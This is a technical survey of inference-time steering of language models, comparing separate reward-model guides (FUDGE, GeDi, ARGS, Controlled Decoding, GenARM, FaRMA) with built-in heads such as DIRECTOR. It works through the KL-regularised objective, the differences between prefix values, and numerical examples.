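# Steering language models at inference time: built-in reward and calibration heads compared with separate reward models

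## What does it mean to steer a language model with a reward while it writes?

Inference-time steering changes what a language model writes while it is writing, without retraining the model for each new goal. A signal predicts how good the text is, or how likely it is to be correct, and the generation procedure uses that signal to favour some continuations. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward-based methods, places this between training with rewards, which changes the model's parameters, and correction after the fact, which revises a finished output. The main attraction of steering is flexibility. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* that a model with updated weights runs efficiently but makes it hard to change the reward afterwards, while an add-on to a frozen model can change from one request to the next.

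### From text to next-token probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, and a stack of layers mixes these vectors so that each position's vector includes information from the positions before it. The vector the layers output at a position is called the hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. The stack of layers is called the backbone.

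A head is a small layer on top of the backbone that turns hidden states into a prediction. The language-model head multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix W, which has one row per vocabulary token, and adds a bias b. The result, Wh + b, contains a score called a logit for each token the model could write next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A token is then drawn from these probabilities and appended to the text, and the process repeats. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, adding a number c to one token's logit multiplies that token's probability by e^c before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. A steering signal can therefore be added directly to the logits.

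The backbone can be used for more than next-token prediction. A head with a single output, instead of one for each token in the vocabulary, turns the same hidden states into a number. Most reward models are built this way.

### What a reward model measures

A reward model is a model that developers train to score text for quality, preference or correctness. In the usual construction they take an existing language model and attach a linear head that reads the hidden state of the last token and returns one number. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a judgement, from a person or another model, about which answer is better. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, links scores to judgements:

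P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that the first is preferred is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 if the first answer leads by 1 and to 0.88 if it leads by 2. Training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. Adding the same constant to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, so a reward of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with other rewards.

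For mathematics or code, developers can label each answer right or wrong instead of comparing pairs of answers. In the version that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats as canonical, the head makes a prediction at every token, and the loss trains each prediction to match the label of the finished answer. The output is then a probability that the answer will turn out correct. It is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the answers with a score of 0.7 are correct. A preference score can't be read this way because its zero point is arbitrary. One weakness of these labels is that a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning counts as correct at every token. Process reward models address this with a label for each reasoning step, but these labels cost more to collect.

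### Reward minus a penalty for drifting away

A procedure that chased the reward alone would settle on whichever text scores highest, however strange, and a learned reward is never perfect. The standard objective therefore charges for distance from the base model, the model that generates text before any steering. Write p for its distribution over answers and q for the steered distribution:

maximise E_q[r] − λ · KL(q ‖ p).

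The first term is the average reward of answers from q. KL(q ‖ p), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(q/p) over answers from q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as q puts more probability on answers that are rare under p. The positive number λ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

This problem has an exact solution, the tilted distribution:

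q(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y) / λ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p(y) · exp(r(y) / λ) over all answers. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a proof of a few lines. For any candidate distribution, the objective equals λ log Z minus λ times the KL divergence from the candidate to the tilted distribution. Z does not depend on the candidate, and a KL divergence is never negative and vanishes only when its two arguments coincide, so the tilted distribution is the one and only maximiser. The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use in control theory to work by Todorov and Kappen in the 2000s, which language-model researchers largely rediscovered for themselves.

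A small case shows it at work. Suppose the answer ends after one more token, there are three candidates, and λ is 1.

| Token | Base probability | Reward | Base × e^reward | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.28 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.38 |
| Third | 0.1 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.34 |

The fourth column sums to 2.154, and dividing by that sum gives the last column. Average reward rises from 0.50 to 1.06 with a KL penalty of 0.30, so the objective is 0.77, which equals log 2.154, consistent with the proof. The probabilities hardly change when λ is 10 (0.57, 0.31, 0.12), but the third token's probability exceeds 0.999 when λ is 0.1.

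Under this formula, a token to which the base model gives probability zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. Adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt changes nothing, which is convenient because Bradley-Terry scores are fixed only up to a constant. Doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving λ, so a value of λ that works with one reward model is a poor guide to the right value for another.

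Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interpret the tilted distribution probabilistically in *Soft Policy Optimization*. If the reward is 0 for a correct answer and −1 for a failure, exp(r/λ) behaves like a probability of success, and the tilted distribution is the base model conditioned on success. When λ is small, failures almost disappear, while correct answers keep roughly the same relative probabilities as in the base model.

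### Why an unfinished text needs a value of its own

In the three-token case, the text ended immediately. A real answer may run to hundreds of tokens, the reward comes only at the end, and Z sums over more possible answers than any machine could list. Because the generation procedure chooses one token at a time, it needs a prefix value, which is a prediction of the finished text's reward based on the unfinished text.

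An ordinary reward model is poor at scoring unfinished answers, because its training uses only the score at the final token. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained reward models on preference pairs, starting from six Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and from Llama 3.1 8B, and tested how often they picked the better of two answers. The standard models were right 84% to 94% of the time on complete answers, but only 48% to 60% of the time on the first half of each answer, where guessing gives 50%. The missing information in half an answer explains little of this drop, since the 32-billion-parameter model reached 89% on the same halves when Nikulkov added loss terms that tie every intermediate score to the final one. Some small models gained much less, and the 1.7-billion-parameter one went only from 52% to 58%. In one example, the prompt asked for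 the first ten Fibonacci numbers and the answer had 10 in place of 8. The score from a model trained with the added terms dropped sharply at the wrong number, while the standard model's scores fluctuated with no clear pattern.

There are two definitions of prefix value in use. The mean value of a prefix s is the average final reward when the base model writes the rest:

V_mean(s) = E[r | s].

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, V_mean(s) is the probability that the base model will finish correctly from s. To steer with it, the procedure multiplies the base probability of each candidate token z by exp(V_mean(s + z) / λ), where s + z is the prefix with z appended, and rescales the results so they sum to 1. Mudgal and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal for a token-by-token objective, which at each step weighs the expected gain in value against the KL divergence of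 that single token choice. (Their λ multiplies the reward, so it is the inverse of the λ above.) They also remark that this objective is more restrictive than the one over whole answers.

The soft value is what the whole-answer objective calls for:

V_soft(s) = λ · log E[exp(r / λ) | s].

The expectation again runs over the base model's continuations, but the exponential gives good outcomes extra weight. Cohen and colleagues show that the soft value approaches the mean as λ grows and the best achievable reward as λ shrinks to zero. In the three-token case it is 0.77, between the mean of 0.5 and the maximum of 2. They also derive the exact next-token rule:

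q(z | s) = p(z | s) · exp((V_soft(s + z) − V_soft(s)) / λ).

When the token probabilities are multiplied over a whole answer, the value differences cancel except for the final reward and the starting value, which gives the tilted distribution. Choosing tokens one at a time by this rule therefore reproduces the whole-answer solution exactly if the soft values are right, which is a strong condition. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) warns that an arbitrary scorer need not satisfy these relations, and that a score for a finished text does not by itself determine how to divide the credit among its tokens.

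Suppose λ is 1 and the base model chooses between tokens A and B with probability 0.5 each. After A, every finished answer has a reward of 1. After B, the base model is equally likely to produce an answer with a reward of 0 or 2. Both tokens have a mean value of 1, so steering by mean value leaves the odds even. The soft value is 1 for A and 1.43 for B, and the exact rule chooses B with probability 0.61. B has the higher soft value because steering at the next step will raise the chance of the better answer from 0.5 to 0.88. The soft value includes the effect of steering through to the end of the answer, while the mean value is calculated as if the base model continued unsteered. Steering by mean value gives an objective of 1.22 here, slightly below the optimal 1.24, but at a λ of 0.25 the gap is considerable, 1.41 against 1.66. Mean values are therefore a reasonable guide when steering is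 gentle, but a worse one when it is strong.

Their advantage is that they are easy to learn. Developers let the base model write many answers, score each finished one, and use squared error to train a predictor of that final score from every prefix. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) objects that this gives every prefix of an answer the same target, however much each part contributed, when the true value is an average over many possible endings. That is a fair description of the data, but predicting the average score over those endings still minimizes squared error. Mudgal and colleagues prove, under regularity conditions, that such training converges to a stationary point of the loss against the true values if the answers come from the base model. The targets are noisy, however, because a long prefix typically occurs once in the training set, with one ending,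 so the predictor has to pool what it learns from similar prefixes.

### Three places to intervene

The simplest way to use a reward is best-of-N, which doesn't change how the model writes. The base model writes N complete answers, a reward model scores them, and the procedure returns the highest-scoring one. It needs no prefix value, and N plays the role of λ, since more samples mean a higher average reward and more distance from the base model. Mudgal and colleagues use a known upper bound on that distance, a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.64 for N = 4 and 1.84 for N = 16. Best-of-4 on the three candidates above returns them with probabilities 0.13, 0.53 and 0.34, for an average reward of 1.21 at an actual KL divergence of 0.52. The tilted distribution would reach 1.26 at the same KL divergence. Best-of-N is therefore slightly below the optimum in this toy case, and Mudgal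 and colleagues cite theoretical work that finds it close to optimal in general. But it can only choose among the answers the base model happened to write.

Reweighting the next token means adding V(s + z) / λ to the logit of each candidate token z at every step, then sampling as usual. This can steer an answer away from a bad continuation before the base model writes it, but every step depends on a prefix value, and an error at one token changes the prefix for all later ones. An intermediate option is to sample several short blocks of text, keep the block with the highest prefix value and continue from there.

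A procedure can also change the hidden state, before the logits are computed. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add a vector u to the hidden state just before the language-model head, so that the logits become W(h + u) + b. To find u, they sample answers, score them, and adjust u to make the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable. The logits shift by Wu, so in a model like Llama 3.1 8B, 4,096 adjustable numbers have to control about 128,000 logits. Entesari and colleagues observe that this kind of steering therefore generally cannot produce the tilted distribution exactly. The length of u is a poor measure of how much it changes the output, because the probabilities stay the same if Wu raises all logits equally. For small u, the KL divergence at a token is about half the variance of the logit shifts, weighted by the base probabilities.

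### Where the scorer sits, and how much it scores at once

Methods that share an objective can differ in how they obtain their scores, including where they compute them. A separate guide is a second model that runs beside the base model and computes its own hidden states from the text. A built-in head is a layer added to the base model that uses the hidden states the base model already computes. Roitman describes both arrangements for value predictors in reinforcement learning, which either share a backbone with the model they evaluate or use a separate network. Developers can replace a separate guide without changing the base model. A built-in head does not need a second backbone, but it depends on what information the base model's hidden states contain.

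Scorers also differ in how many texts they can score in one pass. A scorer with a single output gives the value of the text it has just read, which is enough for best-of-N. Reweighting needs V(s + z) for every candidate z, so a single-output scorer must read each extended text in turn, up to 128,000 per step, unless the procedure limits itself to a shortlist. A vocabulary-wide scorer returns a score for every possible next token in a single pass over s. The prefix scorer of Mudgal and colleagues is a separate guide of this type, which their procedure calls once per generated token.

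| | One text per pass | Every next token per pass |
|---|---|---|
| Separate guide | A second model reads a text and returns one number | A second model reads the prefix and returns a score for each vocabulary token |
| Built-in head | A layer turns the base model's hidden state into one number | A layer turns the base model's hidden state into a score for each vocabulary token |

A linear head's size depends on its number of outputs. With a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a head with one output has 4,097 parameters. A plain linear head with 128,000 outputs has more than half a billion, about as many as the language-model head.

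## How does a separate reward model steer the output?

Separate guides differ mainly in how they score unfinished text. In the formulas, p(z | s) and q(z | s) are again the base and steered probabilities of token z after the prefix s, and ∝ means "equal after rescaling so the probabilities sum to one".

### Predicting an attribute of the finished text

Early designs steered towards a yes-or-no attribute, such as a formal tone, and took their rule from probability theory. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, start from Bayes' rule:

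q(z | s) ∝ p(z | s) · P(a | s + z),

where a is the event that the finished text will have the attribute. The base model supplies the first factor and a small classifier estimates the second. To train the classifier, Yang and Klein label every prefix of a training text with the attribute of the whole text, so it learns to predict how the text will turn out. The log of P(a | s + z) is the soft value, at λ = 1, of a reward that is 0 for success and minus infinity for failure. With a perfect classifier, the rule would therefore sample exactly from the base model conditioned on success. Real classifiers make errors, and Yang and Klein also save work by scoring only the 200 most probable tokens.

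In a poetry test of this method, GPT2-Medium (345 million parameters) was given the first line of a closing couplet from Shakespeare's sonnets and had to write a second line that rhymed, ended a sentence and kept to iambic pentameter. Separate predictors for metre, rhyme and sentence ending each added a log-probability to the logits. The steered model succeeded on 44% of the couplets, compared with 21% for a version fine-tuned on the task and none for the unsteered model, but an automatic grammaticality score fell from 0.52 to 0.44. In one line that had to rhyme with "fear" on the tenth syllable, the steered model wrote "pretty" and then "clear". Scoring only the text written so far would not have favoured choosing "pretty" to prepare for the rhyme.

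Another baseline, PPLM, used predictors that read GPT2-Medium's top hidden layer, and it never produced a valid couplet. Yang and Klein found that its metre and rhyme predictors were very poor, and they suspect that metre and rhyme are hard to extract from that layer. Their own predictors are separate from the base model and read the raw text, which is an advantage when the base model's hidden states lack the information the task needs.

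The FUDGE classifier has to read each candidate token in turn. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoid this with a guide that is itself a language model, trained to write text of a labelled class. It reads the prefix twice, once with the label of the desired class c and once with the label of the opposite class c̄. Each pass returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and Bayes' rule turns the two sets of probabilities into a classification of every possible extension:

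P(c | s + z) = P(c) · g(s + z | c) / [P(c) · g(s + z | c) + P(c̄) · g(s + z | c̄)],

where g is the guide's probability for the text. Suppose the two classes are equally likely so far, and a token has probability 0.02 under the desired label and 0.005 under the opposite one. Appending it raises the probability of the desired class to 0.8.

Words that are common in both classes cancel out. A guide trained on film reviews gives "cinematic" a high probability under both the positive and the negative label, so it can make a text more positive without turning it into a film review. The steering rule multiplies p(z | s) by P(c | s + z)^ω, with ω above 1 to steer more strongly than Bayes' rule would. Krause and colleagues also normalise the guide's log-probabilities by the length of the text, which they found more robust. They steered GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, with a guide of 345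 million, and human raters found that this method controlled sentiment slightly more strongly than PPLM.

### A full-answer reward model applied to prefixes

Steering a chat assistant calls for a guide to something less definite than rhyme, and reward models trained on preference pairs were already available. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, used one without changing it. At each step their procedure takes the k most probable tokens, appends each to the prefix in turn, and computes

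score(z) = LM(z | s) + w · r(s + z),

where LM(z | s) is the base model's output for the token, r is the reward model's score for the extended text, and w is a weight. The greedy version keeps the highest-scoring token, and the stochastic version samples from a softmax over the scores.

The main test used LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, a dataset of answer pairs that crowd workers compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. With k = 10 and w = 1.5, the average reward was 19.56% higher than with greedy decoding. That percentage is hard to interpret because the same reward model steered and scored the answers, and because Bradley-Terry scores have an arbitrary zero point. A GPT-4 evaluation, in which ARGS won or tied 64.33% of comparisons, is better evidence.

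Khanov and colleagues also found that the average reward rose with w up to a point and then fell. They suspect that a large weight favours short-term reward at the expense of coherence. The same model scored both the prefixes and the finished answers, so the decline suggests that its prefix scores were a poor guide to its final scores. The right weight also varies between tasks. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses a weight of 1.0 for its ARGS baseline on HH-RLHF, but 0.5 on two safety benchmarks and two tests of knowledge and reasoning.

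A reward model trained only on final scores can do little better than guess on prefixes, as Nikulkov's tests on half-answers showed. Better generalisation would solve only part of the problem, because r(s + z) measures how good the text would be if it stopped at z, while steering needs a score for what can follow. If a user asks which of two medicines is safer, "That depends on" is a worse complete reply than "The first one", but the best reply may begin with "That depends on".

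One remedy is to generate a continuation after every candidate token and score the longer text, as Transfer-Q does, but this takes a lot of computation for each token. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, ran Transfer-Q with continuations of 20 tokens to save time, so the reward model was still mostly scoring unfinished answers. They also ran ARGS with a 7-billion-parameter reward model on Tulu2 base models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and found that longer answers often degenerated into gibberish.

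### Guides trained on prefixes

The alternative is to train the guide on unfinished texts from the start. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, take texts with a known final reward between 0 and 1 and train the guide to predict that reward from every prefix, with the loss

L = Σ t · (ρ_t − r)² / (1 + 2 + … + l),

where ρ_t is the prediction after t tokens, r is the reward of the whole text and l is its length. Late prefixes count for more, since they contain more of the evidence. During generation, the guide scores the k most probable tokens, and the procedure samples from

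q(z | s) ∝ p(z | s) · exp(β · ρ(s + z)).

Because the rewards lie between 0 and 1, steering can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most e^β.

Deng and Raffel trained GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) as a reward model on two million online comments with human toxicity labels, then used it to steer GPT-2 Large (774 million). For each prompt, they sampled 25 short continuations and recorded the highest toxicity score that an automatic classifier gave any of them. Averaged over prompts, this maximum was lower than for any other method they compared, including several that retrain the base model. The same reward model also reduced toxicity in LLaMA models of up to 65 billion parameters. However, its prediction for a prefix averages over how comments in its training data continued, and the base model might continue the same prefix quite differently.

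Controlled Decoding ties the prefix value to the base model. Besides a scorer trained on the final rewards of the base model's own answers, Mudgal and colleagues propose CD-Q, which uses the fact that the mean value of a prefix equals the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The training target for an unfinished prefix is therefore

target(s) = Σ_z p(z | s) · V(s + z),

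with V taken from the scorer itself, and the target at the end of an answer is the actual reward. Averaging over all next tokens removes some of the noise that comes from relying on a single sampled ending. CD-Q can also learn from answers that another model or a person wrote, provided the base model's probabilities are available during training.

Mudgal and colleagues tested token-wise decoding, which reweights single tokens, and block-wise decoding, which chooses among sampled blocks of text. They used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, as the base model and as the starting point for the scorer. When the reward was the length of the answer, block-wise decoding with six candidates matched best-of-50 in length and KL divergence. On helpfulness and harmlessness, token-wise decoding improved little on the other methods, while block-wise decoding improved substantially but did not match best-of-N.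 Larger blocks generally did better.

The scorers' limited accuracy may explain part of this. On test pairs, they picked the better of two finished answers about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model that supplied their training signal. A single token usually changes the value of a text only slightly, so errors of this size can hide the difference between two tokens, while whole blocks differ more. The CD-Q scorer did transfer well to other base models, performing on par with best-of-N without retraining when Mudgal and colleagues switched to PaLM 2-S for length and PaLM 2-XS for helpfulness and harmlessness.

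### Token probabilities as rewards

A language model already returns a number for every possible next token, and GenARM uses these numbers as rewards. Its guide is an ordinary language model, with token probabilities g(z | s), and the reward of a whole answer is the sum of their logs:

r(y) = Σ_t log g(y_t | s_t),

where s_t is the text before token y_t. Xu and colleagues train the guide with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of complete answers, so that the sum, multiplied by a training constant, is higher for the preferred answer. One pass over the prefix then supplies a score for the whole vocabulary, and the steering rule is

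q(z | s) ∝ p(z | s) · g(z | s)^(1/β).

Xu and colleagues prove that restricting rewards to log-probabilities does not limit what the guide can express at the level of whole answers. For any reward function r, dividing exp(r) by its sum over all answers gives a probability distribution. The log of that distribution differs from r only by a constant for each prompt, which affects neither preferences nor the tilted distribution.

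The theorem does not make the token-by-token rule exact. With both constants set to 1, a perfectly trained guide gives each token a probability proportional to the sum of e^r over all answers that begin with it, regardless of how likely the base model is to write them. In the earlier example, token A led to a certain reward of 1 and token B to an equal chance of 0 or 2, and the exact rule chose B with probability 0.61. GenARM's rule gives the same result if A can lead to two different answers. If A can lead to only one, the rule chooses B with probability 0.76, even though A still leads to a certain reward of 1. A different guide would make the rule exact, but minimizing the training loss does not produce it.

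GenARM still performed well despite this imprecision. In one test, the base model and the guide were both derived from LLaMA-7B, and GPT-4 compared answers to 300 HH-RLHF prompts. It preferred GenARM's answer to ARGS's on 65% of them and ARGS's on 26%. Against direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes the base model on preference pairs, GenARM won 48% of comparisons and lost 45%. A 7-billion-parameter guide also steered Tulu2-70B on AlpacaEval 2, where an automatic judge compares answers to 805 instructions. The guide closed more than 70% of the gap between the plain model and its DPO-trained version.

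GenARM can combine several goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, by training a guide for each and multiplying their probabilities, with an adjustable exponent on each. *PARM* (2025) instead combines preference-specific parameters within one guide, and *UniARM* (2026) extends this single-guide approach.

A pair of models, one aligned and one not, provides a different kind of reward. The exact next-token rule from the previous section can be rearranged to

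log [q(z | s) / p(z | s)] = (V_soft(s + z) − V_soft(s)) / λ.

If an aligned model were the ideal tilted version of the model it started from, subtracting the two log-probabilities would show how much each token adds to the soft value. DPO trains a model in exactly this form, with the scaled log-ratio between the trained model and its starting point as the reward. Developers can also transfer the ratio from a small pair to a larger base model:

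q(z | s) ∝ p(z | s) · [a(z | s) / u(z | s)]^β,

where a and u are the token probabilities of the aligned and unaligned small models. The soft values then reflect the likely continuations of the small unaligned model, so for the larger one they are an approximation.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, combine this ratio with a trained prefix scorer. The ratio adjusts every token, and the scorer ranks blocks of text. In experiments where GPT-2 models of 124 million parameters guided relatives of up to 1.5 billion, the ratio was the better signal for single tokens and the trained scorer was better for blocks, which fits the weak token-wise results of Mudgal and colleagues. With guidance based on a publicly available pair of 7-billion-parameter Tulu models, the length-controlled win rate of Mistral-7B-Instruct against GPT-4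 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 19.5% to 26.5%. For Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct it rose from 25.6% to 33.8%. (Length control corrects for the judge's tendency to favour long answers.)

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, choose tokens almost entirely by the ratio a(z | s) / u(z | s). They observe that even an ideally aligned model can prefer a worse answer if the unaligned model favoured it strongly enough, because the aligned probabilities are the unaligned ones multiplied by a reward factor. They keep only tokens whose probability under the aligned model is at least a fraction α of the most probable token's, then pick the one with the largest ratio.

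Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.001 under the aligned model and 0.6, 0.1 and 0.00001 under the unaligned one. The ratios of aligned to unaligned probability are 1, 3 and 100. With α = 0.1, the filter removes the third candidate, whose high ratio comes from a small change in a very low probability. The procedure then picks the second, while greedy decoding would pick the first.

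Across six preference datasets and four small Llama and Qwen models, this procedure had the highest average reward of the methods compared. With the 0.6-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, it beat greedy decoding from the DPO model on 78% of prompts and had the same win rate against best-of-2, which needs a similar amount of computation. A reward model scored the outputs, which favours a method that optimises reward so directly. Dropping the base probabilities also removes most of what the KL penalty is meant to preserve, so the filter is the only remaining restraint.

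### One call for the whole vocabulary, with the best ending as target

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, propose a guide called FaRMA, which scores the whole vocabulary in one call and aims at a different prefix value. It has the architecture of an ordinary language model, but its output for each token is a value V(s + z) in place of a logit. The steering rule is

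score(z) = log p(z | s) + β · V(s + z),

and the procedure samples from a softmax over the k highest scores. ARGS needs k reward-model calls at every step, where FaRMA needs one.

Training alternates between two losses. The Bradley-Terry loss applies to pairs of complete answers and fixes the values at their final tokens. The other loss applies to prefixes of preferred answers and needs no preference labels:

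½ · [V(s) − max_z V(s + z)]².

The training method is Q-learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, with the prefix as the state and the next token as the action. It moves the value of each prefix towards the value of its best one-token extension. If the two values matched for every prefix, rewards would carry back one token at a time from finished answers to the prompt, and each prefix's value would equal the reward of the best answer that can still follow it. The method is practical because the model outputs a value for every token in the vocabulary, so one pass is enough to find the maximum.

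Rashid and colleagues chose this target because of flaws in earlier ones, including their own. Their previous method, PARGS, applied the Bradley-Terry loss to prefixes and assumed that the first i tokens of a preferred answer are better than the first i tokens of the rejected one. Suppose the best answer beats a middling one, the middling one beats two bad ones, and both bad ones open with the same tokens as the best. This shared opening then loses two of its three comparisons with the middling answer's opening, so it gets a lower learned value.

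A full-answer reward model separate from FaRMA scored the outputs. For summaries of Reddit posts by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the average reward over 100 samples was 2.05 for FaRMA, 1.56 for PARGS, 1.46 for ARGS, 1.15 for Controlled Decoding and 0.98 without steering, with standard errors of 0.15 to 0.19. DPO training reached 2.08. In dialogue with Pythia-2.8B, FaRMA scored 1.80 and ARGS 1.41 over 50 samples. A FaRMA guide half the size, with 1.4 billion parameters, also scored 1.41. With Zephyr-7B, FaRMA (−1.20) and ARGS (−1.35) differed by less than either standard error. FaRMA differs from Controlled Decoding in architecture and training data as well as in its target, so these comparisons cannot show how much of the gain comes from targeting the maximum.

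### Is the base model the problem, or the average?

Rashid and colleagues argue against Controlled Decoding with a small example that compares two prefixes. After the first, the base model is equally likely to write an answer with a reward of 6 or one with a reward of −6. After the second, it always writes an answer with a reward of 4. The mean rewards are 0 and 4, so Controlled Decoding favours the second prefix, although only the first can lead to the best answer. Rashid and colleagues conclude that a prefix's value should not depend on the base model, since the aim is to improve that model.

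The example does not support so broad a conclusion. The soft value also depends on the base model, and at λ = 1 the soft value of the risky prefix is

log(½ · e^6 + ½ · e^(−6)) ≈ 5.31,

which is higher than 4. If the base model considers the two prefixes equally probable, the three definitions of prefix value lead to these choices:

| Prefix value | Risky prefix | Safe prefix | Probability of choosing the risky prefix |
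|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 4 | 0.02 |
| Soft, λ = 1 | 5.31 | 4 | 0.79 |
| Maximum | 6 | 4 | 0.88 |

The plain mean is the wrong measure here because it is calculated as if the rest of the answer were not steered. After the risky prefix, steering at λ = 1 multiplies the odds of the good ending by e^12, so the bad ending almost never occurs. The two prefixes break even at a λ just under 3. Above that, the heavier penalty on drifting from the base model makes the safe prefix the right choice. At λ = 5, for example, the soft value of the risky prefix is only 2.97, because the weaker steering still leaves a real chance of the −6 ending.

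The maximum is the limit of the soft value as λ shrinks to zero. At any larger λ, using the maximum can lead to poor choices because it ignores the base model's probabilities. Suppose the base model writes the good ending after the risky prefix only once in a million times. The maximum is still 6, so FaRMA's rule with β = 1 still picks that prefix with probability 0.88. At the next step, the base model's probabilities enter the score again, and even with the e^12 boost the good ending has a probability of only 0.14. The average reward after the risky prefix is then about −4.3, compared with a guaranteed 4 after the other prefix. The soft value of the risky prefix is −5.85, so the exact rule would almost always avoid it.

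## How can a head inside the model steer each token?

A built-in head can steer each token in two ways. It can score the possible next tokens, and the decoding procedure then changes their probabilities directly. It can also score the current hidden state, which the procedure then moves towards a higher score before choosing the next token.

### One score or a score for every token

Reweighting with a single-output head requires running the backbone on each candidate token z, because the head needs the hidden state for s + z, which the backbone computes only when it processes z. The backbone can reuse its stored results for s and process the candidates in parallel, but with 20 candidates the procedure still discards 19 of the results.

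A vocabulary-wide head avoids the extra computations by scoring each candidate token z as w_z · h + b_z, where h is the hidden state of the prefix. The drawback is that the head scores z before the backbone has processed it. All the head has learned about z is in the weights w_z and the bias b_z, and the context affects the score only through the dot product w_z · h.

### DIRECTOR, a second head over the vocabulary

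*DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) gives a language model a second head, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The two heads share one backbone and are the same size. Like the language-model head, this classifier head multiplies the hidden state by a matrix with one row per token. It then applies the sigmoid σ to each result separately, whereas the language-model head applies a softmax to all of them together. Sigmoid outputs, unlike softmax probabilities, need not sum to one, so the classifier head can rate every candidate as acceptable, or none of them. Each output estimates P_class(z), the probability that a text continuing with token z belongs to a desired class, such as safe replies.

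Ordinary text trains the language-model head with the usual loss L_LM, the negative log-probability of each actual next token. Labelled text trains the classifier head with L_class, the negative log-probability of the correct label at each token. The joint loss is

L = L_LM + γ · L_class,

where γ sets the weight of the classification task. Arora and colleagues alternate between batches of the two kinds, and each batch updates the backbone as well as a head. (Training only the classifier head on a frozen backbone worked less well.) The labelled text includes bad examples, which ordinary language-model training can't use because the model would learn to imitate them.

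In the safety data, as in FUDGE, each label applies to a whole text, so every token of a toxic reply is labeled toxic, including any harmless words before an insult.

At each step of generation, the two heads combine as

P(z) = P_LM(z) · P_class(z)^γ / Z,

where Z rescales the results so they sum to 1. The value of γ can differ from the one in training. At γ = 0 the classifier has no effect, and at γ = 1 the rule is the same as in FUDGE.

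Suppose a user has sent an insult, and there are three candidates for the first word of the reply:

| Token | P_LM | P_class | Steered, γ = 1 | Steered, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You" | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| "I'm" | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| "Thanks" | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

At γ = 1, "You" is still slightly more probable than "Thanks". At γ = 5, which Arora and colleagues used in their best safety model, the probability of "You" falls almost to zero. The odds between the two polite openings change much less, from 1.5 to about 1.1, because the classifier gives them almost the same score.

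A labelled text contains only one next token at each position, so only one sigmoid output receives a label there and the others can drift. Explicit label normalisation adds a squared-error loss that pulls the unlabelled outputs towards 0.5. At a high γ such as 5, a token with a classifier output of 0.5 keeps about 3% of its weight, while one at 0.95 keeps 77%. Steering therefore favours continuations that resemble labelled good replies over those for which there is no evidence.

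### How well DIRECTOR worked

The main experiments used BlenderBot, a dialogue model with 400 million parameters. In the safety test, the prompts were toxic comments from Wikipedia, which the unsteered model tends to answer with toxic replies. In the contradiction test, the model had to continue a conversation without contradicting earlier turns. Automatic classifiers judged the replies. The competing methods used a separate guide model with 300 million parameters. FUDGE used it to reweight the ten most probable tokens, a reranker used it to choose among finished candidate replies, and PACER did both.

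| Method | Safe replies, 400M model | Safe replies, 3B model | Replies without contradiction, 400M model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.607 | 0.561 | 0.770 |
| FUDGE | 0.628 | 0.598 | 0.880 |
| Reranker | 0.746 | 0.666 | 0.870 |
| PACER | 0.731 | 0.714 | 0.915 |
| DIRECTOR | 0.903 | 0.862 | 0.921 |
| DIRECTOR with label normalisation | 0.933 | not reported | 0.942 |

The quality of ordinary conversation hardly changed. Word overlap with human replies, measured by F1 score, was 0.159 for the 400-million-parameter base model and 0.156 for DIRECTOR.

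The reranker used the same classifier that later judged the replies, so disagreement with the judge can hardly explain its safety failures on a quarter of the prompts. More likely, the base model produced no reply to those prompts that the classifier considered safe.

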